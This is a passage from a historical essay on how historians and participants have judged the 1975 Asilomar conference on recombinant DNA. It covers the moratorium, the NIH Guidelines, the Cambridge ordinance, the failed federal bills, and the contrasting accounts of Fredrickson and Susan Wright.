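# How historians have judged the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA

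## What happened at Asilomar and what historians dispute

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, attended the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules in Pacific Grove, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Recombinant DNA is DNA made in a laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy it. Seven months earlier, a group of leading biologists had called for a voluntary halt to certain recombinant DNA experiments because nobody knew whether organisms carrying such DNA could spread disease. The participants agreed to resume work, with stricter safety rules for experiments judged riskier. Those rules became the starting point for US government policy. Scientists often remember the meeting as a model of self-regulation, in which researchers set and apply the limits on their own work. But many historians and sociologists argue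 that it kept the public and the law out of the decision.

### From one experiment to a moratorium

The trouble began with Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University who wanted to use a virus to carry foreign genes into animal cells. He chose SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some early batches of polio vaccine. In spring 1971 the Stanford group began preparing to join SV40 DNA to genes from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Janet Mertz, a graduate student there, was curious whether bacteria would copy the virus's DNA.

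Mertz described the plan that June at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist on the staff, telephoned Berg to object. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Pollack argued that nobody should put genes from a possible cancer virus into an organism that grows inside people. Berg asked other scientists for their views and in the autumn postponed the step involving *E. coli*. A first, smaller meeting at Asilomar followed in January 1973, but it dealt with the hazards of tumour viruses, and its proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

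By then the technique had become much easier. Researchers in San Francisco had isolated an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, so any two pieces cut with it will join. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used it to combine two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass to one another. Boyer described the work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an annual research meeting in New Hampshire. On the last morning, the participants who were still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and voted to publish their request. The Academy then asked Berg for help.

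Berg had new reasons for concern because, according to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists were asking for plasmids to do the tumour-virus experiment he had given up. His committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974 and published a letter with eleven signatures in *Science* that July. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), known as the "Berg letter", asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early in 1975.

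The scientists who called for a moratorium acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The moratorium had no legal force, but every laboratory observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

### The meeting

Five scientists organised the conference: Berg, David Baltimore of MIT, Sydney Brenner of the Medical Research Council in Cambridge, England, Richard Roblin of Harvard and Maxine Singer of NIH. The National Academy of Sciences sponsored it, and the National Cancer Institute (part of NIH) and the National Science Foundation paid for it. Invitations went to people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA work, experts on its hazards and scientists picked by the session chairs. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*,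 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The list of names that Fredrickson prints has only 16 journalists, which is probably the better figure, since an eyewitness also counted 16. The journalists all agreed to file nothing until the meeting ended. A few participants worked for companies, including Merck, General Electric and Searle.

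Roger Dworkin, an Indiana University law professor, attended as one of four lawyers. In *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, Dworkin (1978) wrote that for three days the gathering was hard to tell from an ordinary scientific conference. One lawyer spoke briefly on the Monday, and the other three had to wait until Wednesday night. Dworkin then told the scientists that they might be legally liable for injuries their work caused. Any lawyer would have thought this obvious, but it frightened the audience. The organisers worked through most of that night on a draft statement.

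Participants received the draft at 8.30 on Thursday morning and had to finish with it by noon. Brenner forced an early show of hands on whether work should proceed with safeguards, and the room voted overwhelmingly in favour. The details were harder to settle. Participants proposed amendments faster than people could write them down, and Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. At the end, four or five people voted against the statement, including Cohen, James Watson and Joshua Lederberg. The near-unanimous vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who scorned the whole proceeding, told Fredrickson years later that he had voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

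They had agreed on a method for matching containment to risk. Containment means keeping organisms from escaping, and it takes two forms. Physical containment relies on laboratory barriers such as safety cabinets, airlocks and negative air pressure. In biological containment, the host bacteria, and the plasmids or viruses that carry DNA into them, are too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Brenner championed biological containment at the meeting. It did much to make agreement possible, because it allowed worrying experiments to go ahead without elaborate physical barriers for each one. The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), set out four levels of containment, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk.

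The organisers thought DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, was the most likely to contain viruses that could infect people. Copying random fragments of monkey DNA in bacteria therefore required moderate-risk containment: gloves for handling infectious material, safety cabinets, a restricted laboratory under negative pressure, and a host and carrier with a demonstrably limited ability to grow outside the laboratory. The same experiment with frog DNA required only low-risk containment, where the main precautions were restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, cabinets for procedures likely to create aerosols, and the safest host and carrier available. The requirements for monkey DNA could be relaxed once researchers knew what the fragments contained.

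Nobody had measured these risks. Berg and colleagues called the early estimates "difficult and intuitive" and expected to revise them in either direction. They also put off some experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and making harmful products in cultures of more than ten litres.

### Guidelines, Cambridge and the easing of the rules

The new NIH advisory committee met immediately after the conference and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules. The full NIH Guidelines followed on 23 June 1976, with physical containment graded from P1 to P4. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded research, and the penalty for breaking them was the loss of that funding. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson 1982), other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies chose to comply.

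On the day NIH issued the Guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on whether to allow the research. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory with $500,000 from NIH, and some of its biologists objected, notably Ruth Hubbard and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a longtime opponent of the university, took up their cause. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The historian Christoffer Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, describes a six-month ban on all recombinant DNA work, but the contemporary report gives more detail about the vote.

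The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a panel of nine citizens. Some people wanted seats for declared supporters and opponents of the research, but the official responsible for forming the board rejected this idea in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

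The council passed most of their recommendations into law on 7 February 1977, by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH Guidelines binding on every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, regardless of who funded it. Laboratories working at P3 had to use specially weakened hosts and carriers, and had to try to check whether experimental organisms were surviving in their workers. A city biohazards committee could inspect them. Violations carried a fine of $200 a day and could lead to a laboratory being closed. The city also banned the experiments that NIH classed as most hazardous. The ordinance was the first law in the United States to regulate recombinant DNA research.

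NIH soon began to relax its rules. It revised the Guidelines at the end of 1978 and in January 1980 lowered the requirements for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain used as host in about 80% of the work. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research entirely. Leber notes that Harvard's P3 laboratory never housed a P3 experiment, because by the time it was ready the scientist behind it could do the same work in an ordinary room. Historians disagree about why NIH relaxed the rules so far.

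In 1981 Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, and Allan Campbell, who had attended, proposed turning what remained of the NIH Guidelines into a voluntary code. The NIH committee considered a version of this proposal but chose a more modest revision by 17 votes to 3. From April 1982 the Guidelines were much looser but still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. That June the committee also declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to make biological weapons, reasoning that the 1972 international convention already covered it.

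### What is in dispute

Hardly anyone contests this outline, but historians dispute its significance, and four writers have done much to shape that dispute. Donald Fredrickson directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, issued the Guidelines and later wrote a history of the controversy he had managed. Susan Wright, a historian of science, was an activist in Science for the People, the radical scientists' group whose open letter to the conference had demanded public involvement. Charles Weiner, a historian at MIT, began recording the controversy as it happened, and he and his team interviewed 122 people involved in it, including 36 who had been at Asilomar. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, did not take part in the meeting and later studied it as a case in the politics of expertise. Three of the four were close to the events, and later histories drew much of their evidence from Weiner's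 archive.

Whether Asilomar succeeded depends on the test. Research resumed within days of the conference, but that test was easy to meet because the moratorium was voluntary and, as Dworkin observed, giving up the research never came up at the meeting.

The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that nobody had inadvertently produced a new epidemic pathogen in three decades of such research. This record does not by itself show that the conference prevented harm, because it would have been just as clean without rules if the feared hazards were never real. Fredrickson wanted to exclude both the safety record and the technique's later achievements from the argument, because the participants could act only on what they knew in 1975.

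Asilomar's effect on public trust is harder to judge. Fredrickson, who admired the conference, wrote that about five years of recrimination and anxiety followed it. Yet in Cambridge, where suspicion was high, citizens who heard the evidence themselves accepted the research under rules close to NIH's. Asilomar may have preserved some of the trust behind that decision, or the city may have had to build it from scratch.

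Asilomar's legitimacy is a separate question from its results, because a decision can turn out well even if the wrong people made it. Dworkin defended the organisers' good faith, since they had halted their own work and invited both critics and the press. But he argued that scientists who rule on scientists invite the charge that foxes are guarding the chicken coop, a charge they cannot answer. He also thought the participants had neither the training nor the wish to weigh economics or ethics. Admirers and critics of Asilomar can agree on nearly all the facts and still disagree about the conference, because admirers tend to argue from the resumed research and the absence of an epidemic, while critics argue from legitimacy.

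Critics also accuse the conference of pre-emption, by which they can mean two things. One is that the scientists acted first so that legislation would seem unnecessary. Dworkin heard speakers say repeatedly that it was crucial to avoid outside control, and he advised them that, if this was their aim, they should err on the side of regulating themselves too much. This is good evidence that many participants hoped to avoid outside control, but it doesn't show that the conference prevented legislation, because the failure of every federal bill in the following years has more than one possible explanation.

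The other meaning is that the scientists were the first to decide which questions counted. People who asked about public policy during the technical sessions got no answer, or were told that such questions were out of order until Wednesday night. The conference treated recombinant DNA as a laboratory safety problem for experts and set aside ethical, social and military questions. This approach may be called technical framing.

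Cambridge is a reason to keep the two meanings separate. The city passed an ordinance, so the scientists had not prevented legislation there. But the ordinance covers containment, training, the health of laboratory workers and even rodents, and does not address ethics, patents or weapons. Those subjects may simply have been outside the scope of a health code. Still, the councillors took the decision away from the scientists and then regulated much the same dangers the scientists had listed.

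## Donald Fredrickson and the case that Asilomar succeeded

Donald Fredrickson did not attend Asilomar. He became director of NIH in July 1975, five months afterwards, and inherited the job of turning the conference's principles into rules. He admitted in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, written soon after the guidelines were first revised, that he had barely heard of the enzymes that cut DNA. He later estimated that recombinant DNA took at least half his time from 1976 to 1978. He also wrote the 1991 essay on the conference and a 2001 memoir, *The Recombinant DNA Controversy*. He was more willing than the conference's organisers to list its faults.

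### What the conference achieved and left undone

In the essay, Fredrickson called the agreement a "difficult and commendable achievement". American biologists were used to public money and little outside control, and he thought they had put that freedom at risk by restricting themselves. He also credited the conference with practical results. A working group under the microbiologist Richard Novick brought a long report on how to classify and monitor experiments. Participants found it overwhelming, but NIH's advisory committee later used it as a template. Fifteen years later, Fredrickson still thought the final statement was fair, because it neither predicted benefits nor dismissed any hazard that people then thought possible.

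Fredrickson acknowledged gaps in the conference's work. Novick's report had considered how unlikely *E. coli* K-12 was to become a dangerous pathogen, but the debate moved too fast for anyone to reflect on this, and experts did not dismiss the danger until 1977. The participants never formally discussed the letter from Science for the People. The president of the National Academy of Sciences remarked that the final statement addressed only specialists, so it probably did little to prepare the public for the argument that followed. In the memoir, Fredrickson added that the containment scheme "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". The scheme restricted some of the experiments that could have measured those risks.

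Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge review board and wrote a history of the controversy, had suggested that the organisers could have asked health organisations to nominate experts, invited papers openly, and approached environmental and occupational-health groups. He conceded that they might then have lost control of the issues. Fredrickson listed these alternatives in a footnote but did not respond to them. He complained that critics had drawn up such lists long before anyone could properly assess the conference's outcomes. That complaint is hard to reconcile with his wish to exclude the safety record and the scientific benefits from the evidence.

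### How NIH opened the process

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) agreed on draft Guidelines in La Jolla, California, on 5 December 1975. When its chairman, Hans Stetten, telephoned NIH director Fredrickson with the news, he learned that Fredrickson wanted a public hearing. Stetten went back to his colleagues with his shoulders drooping. No law required a hearing, and many scientists resented the idea, but Fredrickson thought that only a public hearing could lower the tension and prepare NIH to defend its decisions.

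The hearing took place in February 1976, before a separate panel that advised the director. Speakers disagreed widely about the risks, but the rules changed little as a result. NIH mainly added administrative provisions and replaced some "shoulds" with "shalls". It did publish the transcripts, letters and other documents, which by 1978 ran to 4,015 pages and were available through about 600 public libraries.

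The environmental review went less smoothly. A 1969 law required federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before any action that would significantly affect the environment. In spring 1976 NIH learned that it might be accused of breaking this law if it issued the Guidelines before publishing a statement. Fredrickson issued them anyway in June, then released a draft statement in September and the final one in October 1977. He argued that scientists were becoming less willing to follow the voluntary agreements, and that towns would regulate or ban the research without a federal standard.

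Opponents filed two lawsuits in May 1977. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, asked a court to stop all recombinant DNA research, and the plaintiffs in the other suit tried to block a government experiment on the risks. The court in the second case refused an injunction in March 1978, finding that NIH had taken a "hard look" at the consequences. However, the public had received the environmental analysis only after the rules took effect.

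Within six months of their release, the Guidelines clearly needed revision, but they contained no procedure for it. Fredrickson counted this omission among NIH's own mistakes. RAC proposed a complete rewrite in September 1977, and NIH held a two-day hearing that December. Joseph Califano, whose Department of Health, Education and Welfare included NIH, then invited further comment, and the department's chief lawyer chaired another hearing in September 1978. NIH staff worked through the testimony and 170 letters. The new rules took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered containment for others, returned some responsibility to research institutions, and included a procedure for further changes.

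The department also rebuilt RAC with more members from outside science, and Califano took over the power to appoint them. Walters, who wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, says this made the committee broadly representative of public opinion. Fredrickson did not initiate the change, and according to the National Library of Medicine, he accepted lay members with reservations because he feared they could not fully assess the science. He changed his mind when he saw that they eased the political tension under a new chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton.

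### Why the federal bills failed

Fredrickson began 1977 wanting federal standards that would cover everyone, including companies. He chaired a committee of about 25 federal agencies that looked for existing powers to impose them. That March, in *An Overview of the Role of NIH and Other Federal Agencies*, Fredrickson (1977) told a National Academy of Sciences forum that no law or combination of laws would clearly allow this. The law on toxic chemicals exempted small quantities used in research. The law on communicable disease would apply only if officials assumed that the new organisms could make people ill. In the discussion, Norton Zinder, who had signed the Berg letter, surprised himself by pleading for federal legislation. He said that different rules in each state and city would lead to "chaos, confusion, and ultimately to hypocrisy".

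Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills. The most modest, according to the National Library of Medicine, came from Fredrickson's staff and would have replaced local rules with temporary federal ones. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's bill in April 1977 and then rewrote it. In *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, the magazine Reason attacked a Kennedy bill under which a federal commission would license laboratories, send inspectors and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day.

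Fredrickson helped rouse opposition to the proposed legislation. On 23 February 1977 NIH invited leading scientists to read selected passages of it, including the heavy penalties. Fredrickson recorded that the bad-tempered Academy forum two weeks later ended their remaining indifference, and that scientific organisations then appealed strongly to Congress. He also defended the Guidelines in person. In an NIH letter of June 1977 he told Joshua Lederberg about meeting Kennedy's staff, some of whom believed that a new study had exposed a serious loophole.

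But the scientists were trying to shape legislation as well as block it. Walter Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported an intensive effort to head off the strictest provisions, especially Kennedy's, and deep concern that a federal law would let states and cities impose something worse. Harvard lobbied for a clause that would override local rules. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, the university withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment softened the language on federal standards, and Representative Harley Staggers then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new one.

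The National Library of Medicine attributes the bills' failure to divisions in Congress, where some members wanted strong penalties while others trusted scientists or deferred to local governments. In an interview that Grace (2015) cites in *The Asilomar Conference*, Berg said the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in banning the research. These explanations are compatible. The lobbying probably hurt the strict bills most, but it cannot by itself explain why Congress also failed to pass a mild law that many scientists wanted.

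Asilomar's part in this was indirect. Congress still took up the subject after the conference, but the conference had led to rules that were already in force, and these probably made it easier for a divided Congress to do nothing.

### How strong the case for success is

Fredrickson's conclusions shifted over the years. At the end of his early history, he wrote that uncertainty about risk is a compelling reason for caution and that scientists must respond in the same way next time. He blamed the trouble that followed on overreaction and exploitation. The closing chapters of his memoir, *The Recombinant DNA Controversy*, are more concerned with keeping a public forum for difficult research. The foreword relates that he had opposed abolishing RAC in 1980 and 1981 and regretted a later director's attempt to abolish it in 1996. RAC reviewed gene therapy experiments on the public record, whereas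 the Food and Drug Administration reviewed them in private. Fredrickson also worried that universities and companies had become too eager to patent genes. Struhl (2001), in a review of the memoir, was disappointed that he gave these questions so little space.

Berg and Singer (1995), two of the conference's organisers, were more confident. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, they argued that scientists had benefited from being open about the risks. Public debate produced a consensus for a measured approach, the country avoided restrictive national legislation, and officials adopted rules that began strict and loosened as knowledge grew. They also cited the clean safety record since then. They recommended the approach to other regulators, who often act only after something dramatic has gone wrong or keep strict rules in place after learning that a risk is minimal. They defended the conference's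 narrow agenda as well. The organisers had deliberately left out the ethics of genetic engineering, partly for lack of time and partly because its applications were still speculative.

In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) describe four decades under the NIH Guidelines as successful self-regulation. They attribute this success to researchers' willingness to pause exciting experiments, their concern for public health, and an openness to other disciplines, the media and the public that nobody has matched since.

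LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on RAC, made the most persuasive version of the case in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He argued that caution was prudent in 1975, even if it later proved unnecessary, because nobody then had a firm basis for estimating the harm. He estimated that the caution caused a delay of two or three years at most, though that is an insider's judgement. His argument does not rely on the clean safety record, and it is consistent with Fredrickson's rule about hindsight.

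Some of the praise is too generous. Berg and Singer call the relaxation of the rules "timely", yet Fredrickson wrote that the Guidelines were "practically frozen" for two and a half years. "Self-regulation" is also a loose name for what happened after June 1976, because a government agency issued the rules and held hearings that many scientists had not wanted. Struhl, who worked with recombinant DNA at the time, recalled that laboratories followed the rules grudgingly because almost no one doing the experiments thought the work was dangerous, except perhaps in very special cases. Some of the openness that Baskin and colleagues credit to researchers came from Fredrickson or Califano.

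Grace, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who was looking for lessons about risks from AI, asked whether the conference's precautions would have worked if the dangers had been real. Grace concluded that they would have helped somewhat, though perhaps not enough. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. Reducing the chance of escape also helps less when a single escape would be catastrophic. If organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the chance, they halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but they delay the escape of one that can destroy civilisation by only about a month.

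Grace also asked whether the scientists would have stopped if the evidence had looked worse. They already had a category of experiments to defer, and could have moved more work into it. But Berg, Watson and Singer had all noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe, while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack, whose telephone call to Berg began the affair, said he would probably have rationalised his concerns away if they had affected his own work. Grace could not say whether such a group would have halted much of its own science on suspicion alone. The clearest benefit was a side effect of the process, in which biologists who had entered the field without training in handling microbes learned to work more safely.

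The United States would probably have had some rules without the Asilomar meeting, since the Berg letter had already asked NIH for them. The meeting produced a graded scheme with substantial international agreement behind it and ended the moratorium. That was a real achievement, though smaller than preventing an epidemic or inventing the regulation of biology.

### NIH as funder and overseer

Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, objected that NIH could not regulate research it paid for without an irreconcilable conflict of interest. Fredrickson partly agreed. At the 1977 forum, he said that NIH did not intend to become a regulatory agency, and that it would be inappropriate for it to inspect laboratories and enforce standards it had helped to set. Then the bills failed, no new regulator took over, and NIH continued to oversee the research.

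Enforcement had a mixed record. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) cited a report in *Science* that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had used an uncertified biological component and not recorded it in the official logbook. A system that depended on researchers' own records could easily miss such violations. NIH acted firmly after Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation in 1980 to treat two patients with recombinant DNA, one in Israel and one in Italy. Fredrickson appointed a committee of NIH employees to investigate and imposed the harsh penalties it recommended, which affected Cline's current grants and his chances of new ones for three years. NIH could not penalise companies without federal grants in this way, although Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent proposals to RAC.

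Walters thought that combining oversight with funding had worked reasonably well, because most of the money was federal and RAC met in public. But he also saw good theoretical reasons to separate the two in future.

Fredrickson also had a conflict of interest, because he was judging his own conduct in the memoir. Struhl called it accurate and well balanced, but he was hardly neutral, having performed an experiment that was nearly banned. Praise from Francine Simring is better evidence, because her organization, Friends of the Earth, sued NIH two months after the 1977 forum. At the forum, she congratulated Fredrickson on releasing so many documents, though she pointed out that NIH had published only "some" of the correspondence. Fredrickson also reported things that help his critics, such as the meeting at which NIH showed scientists the penalty clauses. He is therefore a fairly reliable guide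 to what he did. His claims about what would have happened otherwise, for instance if NIH had waited for the environmental statement, deserve more caution.

### Local law around Boston

Berg and Singer counted the absence of restrictive federal law as a benefit, while critics say scientists escaped proper control. Both sides have tended to assume that light regulation suited the scientists. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) found that biotechnology companies around Boston came to value strict local rules because they were predictable.

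In 1980 Biogen, whose founders included scientists from Harvard and MIT, was looking for an American laboratory. An investor warned that the local biohazards committee would limit its work in Cambridge. The company chose the city anyway, partly because "the battle" had already "been fought" there, while the outcome in neighbouring towns was uncertain. Its enquiry revealed that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its 1977 rules a year after passing them. Biogen helped the city revive the rules and extend them to large-scale production. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted an annual permit review that might shut down an expensive plant. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of modified bacteria down a sink, and the company's president sampled water from the sewers. Biogen still opened its pilot plant the following year.

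The Genetics Institute, another new company, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA rules. About 200 residents turned out to consider the plan, the aldermen would not issue a permit, and the company gave up the site. It opened a laboratory in Boston after another dispute, then settled in Cambridge in 1982. Banks and landlords later asked the Cambridge committee for documents showing a company had passed its review, because public opposition could delay a costly building that was hard to use for anything else. By 2024, ninety communities in the area had their own rules.

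This evidence comes from one region, and Biogen also wanted to be close to MIT and Harvard. In California, companies favoured towns with lenient or indifferent governments, and the industry grew quickly there too. University scientists had different interests from companies, and Baltimore complained that Cambridge prohibited experiments that NIH allowed. Still, Scheffler gives good reason to doubt that binding law would necessarily have stifled the technology. Around Boston, towns applied the NIH rules to companies that NIH could not regulate. They could do this partly because Congress never passed the federal override of local rules that Fredrickson's staff and Harvard had wanted.

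## Susan Wright and the case that interests decided the rules

Berg and Singer described rules that began strict and loosened as knowledge grew, but Susan Wright thought knowledge had much less influence on them. In *Molecular Politics* (Wright, 1994), a history of American and British policy on genetic engineering from 1972 to 1982, she argued that governments, companies and scientists shaped the rules to suit themselves. A shorter essay, *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 1996, online 2016), attributes the outcome to "the exertion of social interests" rather than to the solution of technical problems.

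### The argument and how Wright made it

Wright starts by pointing out that in 1975 nobody knew how dangerous recombinant organisms might be. In her view, much of that uncertainty remained when the controls were relaxed, so the facts could not have determined either the strict rules of 1976 or the weak ones of 1982. This is plausible, but by itself it does little to show that interests decided the rules. Facts never determine a policy on their own, because somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept, and officials can make that decision through honest judgement as well as to favour the powerful.

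Wright argued that Asilomar settled who would make the rules for recombinant DNA research. In her view, the conference's technical framing and its guest list, made up mainly of biomedical researchers, made the subject seem a natural matter for people with technical knowledge. The committees that wrote the American and British rules inherited this assumption, which Wright thought reflected the interests of elite researchers and of industry.

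Wright also compared Britain and the United States, which faced the same science but had different policies from 1976 to 1978. She traced the difference to trade unions, which had seats on Britain's oversight body, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), but not on the American committees. After 1978, both governments worried about losing a new industry to foreign competitors, and both adopted similar, weaker controls.

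Wright's method combines two ideas about power. The first is Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's reply to political scientists such as Robert Dahl, who had studied power by looking at who won open disputes. Bachrach and Baratz argued that powerful people can also keep a dispute from starting. The second is the philosopher Michel Foucault's view that accepted ways of speaking are a form of power, because they determine which statements sound sensible and who is qualified to make them. A committee that talks only about containment levels, for example, keeps weapons off the agenda without anyone having to argue against discussing them.

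Wright drew her evidence from interviews and dozens of archives. She thought genetic engineering might be the best documented technology ever to leave a laboratory, because of photocopiers and open-government laws. She used transcripts of closed meetings, a microbiologist's telephone log, and minutes of talks between drug companies and the federal health department. One of those talks took place in October 1978, a month after the department's last public hearing on the revised NIH Guidelines and two months before NIH released them. The companies clearly had access at a useful moment, but that doesn't prove they influenced the Guidelines.

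One reviewer admired the two decades of research behind the book but expected its theory to cause problems. That doubt is reasonable, because interest-group analysis depends on people knowing what they want and pressing for it, while Foucault thought that ways of speaking help form those wants. If a virologist sincerely believes that the rules are excessive, it's hard to say which, if either, of Wright's two kinds of power is at work.

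### Who was missing from Asilomar

Archival work published for the fiftieth anniversary supports much of what Wright said about the conference. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, reports that Berg seems to have largely chosen the participants himself. They did not include Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had isolated the first restriction enzyme, a type of enzyme that cuts DNA, and had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons. Cobb found no sign in Berg's or Meselson's papers that anyone had considered inviting Meselson.

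The organisers did consider Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who belonged to a branch of Science for the People. Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that the head of one of the conference's working groups asked Signer about the hazards of hybrid organisms. Signer proposed discussing eugenics and the control of research instead, and the organisers did not invite him.

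David Baltimore opened the meeting by calling recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", and then ruled the subject out of the discussion. The working group on plasmids had just urged an international treaty against altering microbes for any military purpose. In the final session, participants asked what had happened to the group's statement. Baltimore said the organisers had left it out deliberately, because the meeting was split over whether it was a practical matter or a philosophical one about free inquiry. Berg offered a substitute statement that some experiments should not be done with the containment available at the time. It passed with only a few dissenters and did not mention weapons.

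Wright recovered this exchange from the conference tapes, and it is strong evidence for her claim about the agenda, because it shows that the organisers knew about the question, thought it serious and removed it. It is weaker evidence that they were protecting elite science, since a chairman who needs agreement by noon has a reason to avoid divisive subjects anyway. Baltimore also returned to the matter afterwards, and learned from a US arms-control official that the 1972 convention on biological weapons already covered new ones. The convention's member countries adopted this reading in 1980. But the Soviet Union had begun a weapons programme using recombinant DNA even before Asilomar, so the subject deserved more attention than it got.

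Some of the absences had nothing to do with keeping critics out. Jonathan King of Science for the People said it would have been "a set-up" to have one left-winger among 150 people. Niels Jerne, a Danish immunologist, accepted a place on the organising committee and then took no part. He blamed illness, but a colleague remembered him saying that "the whole damn thing was wrong", because scientists should be free to follow their curiosity. As Cobb points out, Jerne's presence might have made it harder to agree on any restrictions.

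### How early the money mattered

Wright described how people envisioned a commercial future for recombinant DNA between 1974 and 1976. Yi traces these ideas back to November 1969, when Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student, proposed using bacteria with transplanted genes to make human hormones. In May 1974 The New York Times reported that such bacteria might produce insulin. Stanford's licensing manager saw the article and approached Stanley Cohen, who submitted an invention disclosure on 24 June. The Berg letter appeared a month later, signed by Cohen and Boyer among others. Stanford applied for a patent that November.

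Just before the conference, John Morrow, a student of Berg's who had worked with Cohen and Boyer on copying frog DNA in bacteria, asked how they could patent work that NIH had mainly paid for. Berg had reservations about patents and feared that publicity would disrupt the discussion of safety. At Asilomar, Robert Helling, another of Cohen's co-authors, asked him about the patent application, and Cohen refused to discuss it.

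Commercial interest was therefore present at Asilomar, and the organisers had a reason to keep quiet about it. This partly supports Wright's case. But most participants seem not to have known about the patent, so it can hardly explain how they voted, and Berg, who did know about it, disliked it. Yi's evidence shows that the interest existed, but not that it determined the conference's terms.

For the next few years the rules influenced the companies more than the other way around. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory. Boyer's new company, Genentech, avoided this requirement by hiring chemists to build an artificial gene, which did not raise the same worry about unknown fragments of animal DNA. The method worked for a simpler hormone in 1977 and for insulin in September 1978. One of the chemists, Arthur Riggs, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a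 change in the plan". Yi suggests that without Asilomar somebody else might have won the race to produce human insulin.

### How experts cleared *E. coli* K-12

Wright's best test case is a series of three expert meetings on risk, which she first analysed in a 1986 article, *Molecular Biology or Molecular Politics?*, and later in a chapter of the book. If interests played a part, they should have affected which hazards the experts chose to discuss and how other people interpreted their conclusions.

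The first meeting, in Bethesda, Maryland, on 31 August 1976, brought together specialists on gut bacteria. They doubted that *E. coli* K-12 could cause an epidemic. They were less sure about other hazards, such as a laboratory worker becoming infected or K-12 passing foreign DNA to hardier bacteria. According to Wright, they nevertheless concentrated on the risk of an epidemic because that was what frightened the public and they had a reassuring answer to it. One participant remarked that this was molecular politics rather than molecular biology.

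A larger workshop followed in June 1977 at Falmouth, Massachusetts. Participants considered whether inserted DNA could make K-12 dangerous, whether the strain could settle in the human gut, and whether it could pass its plasmids to other bacteria. Because the workshop was about K-12, they said little about other hosts. The chairman, the physician Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to Fredrickson on 14 July that the participants agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. They had not agreed unanimously about transfer to wild strains, and some of them complained to NIH that the letter was misleading.

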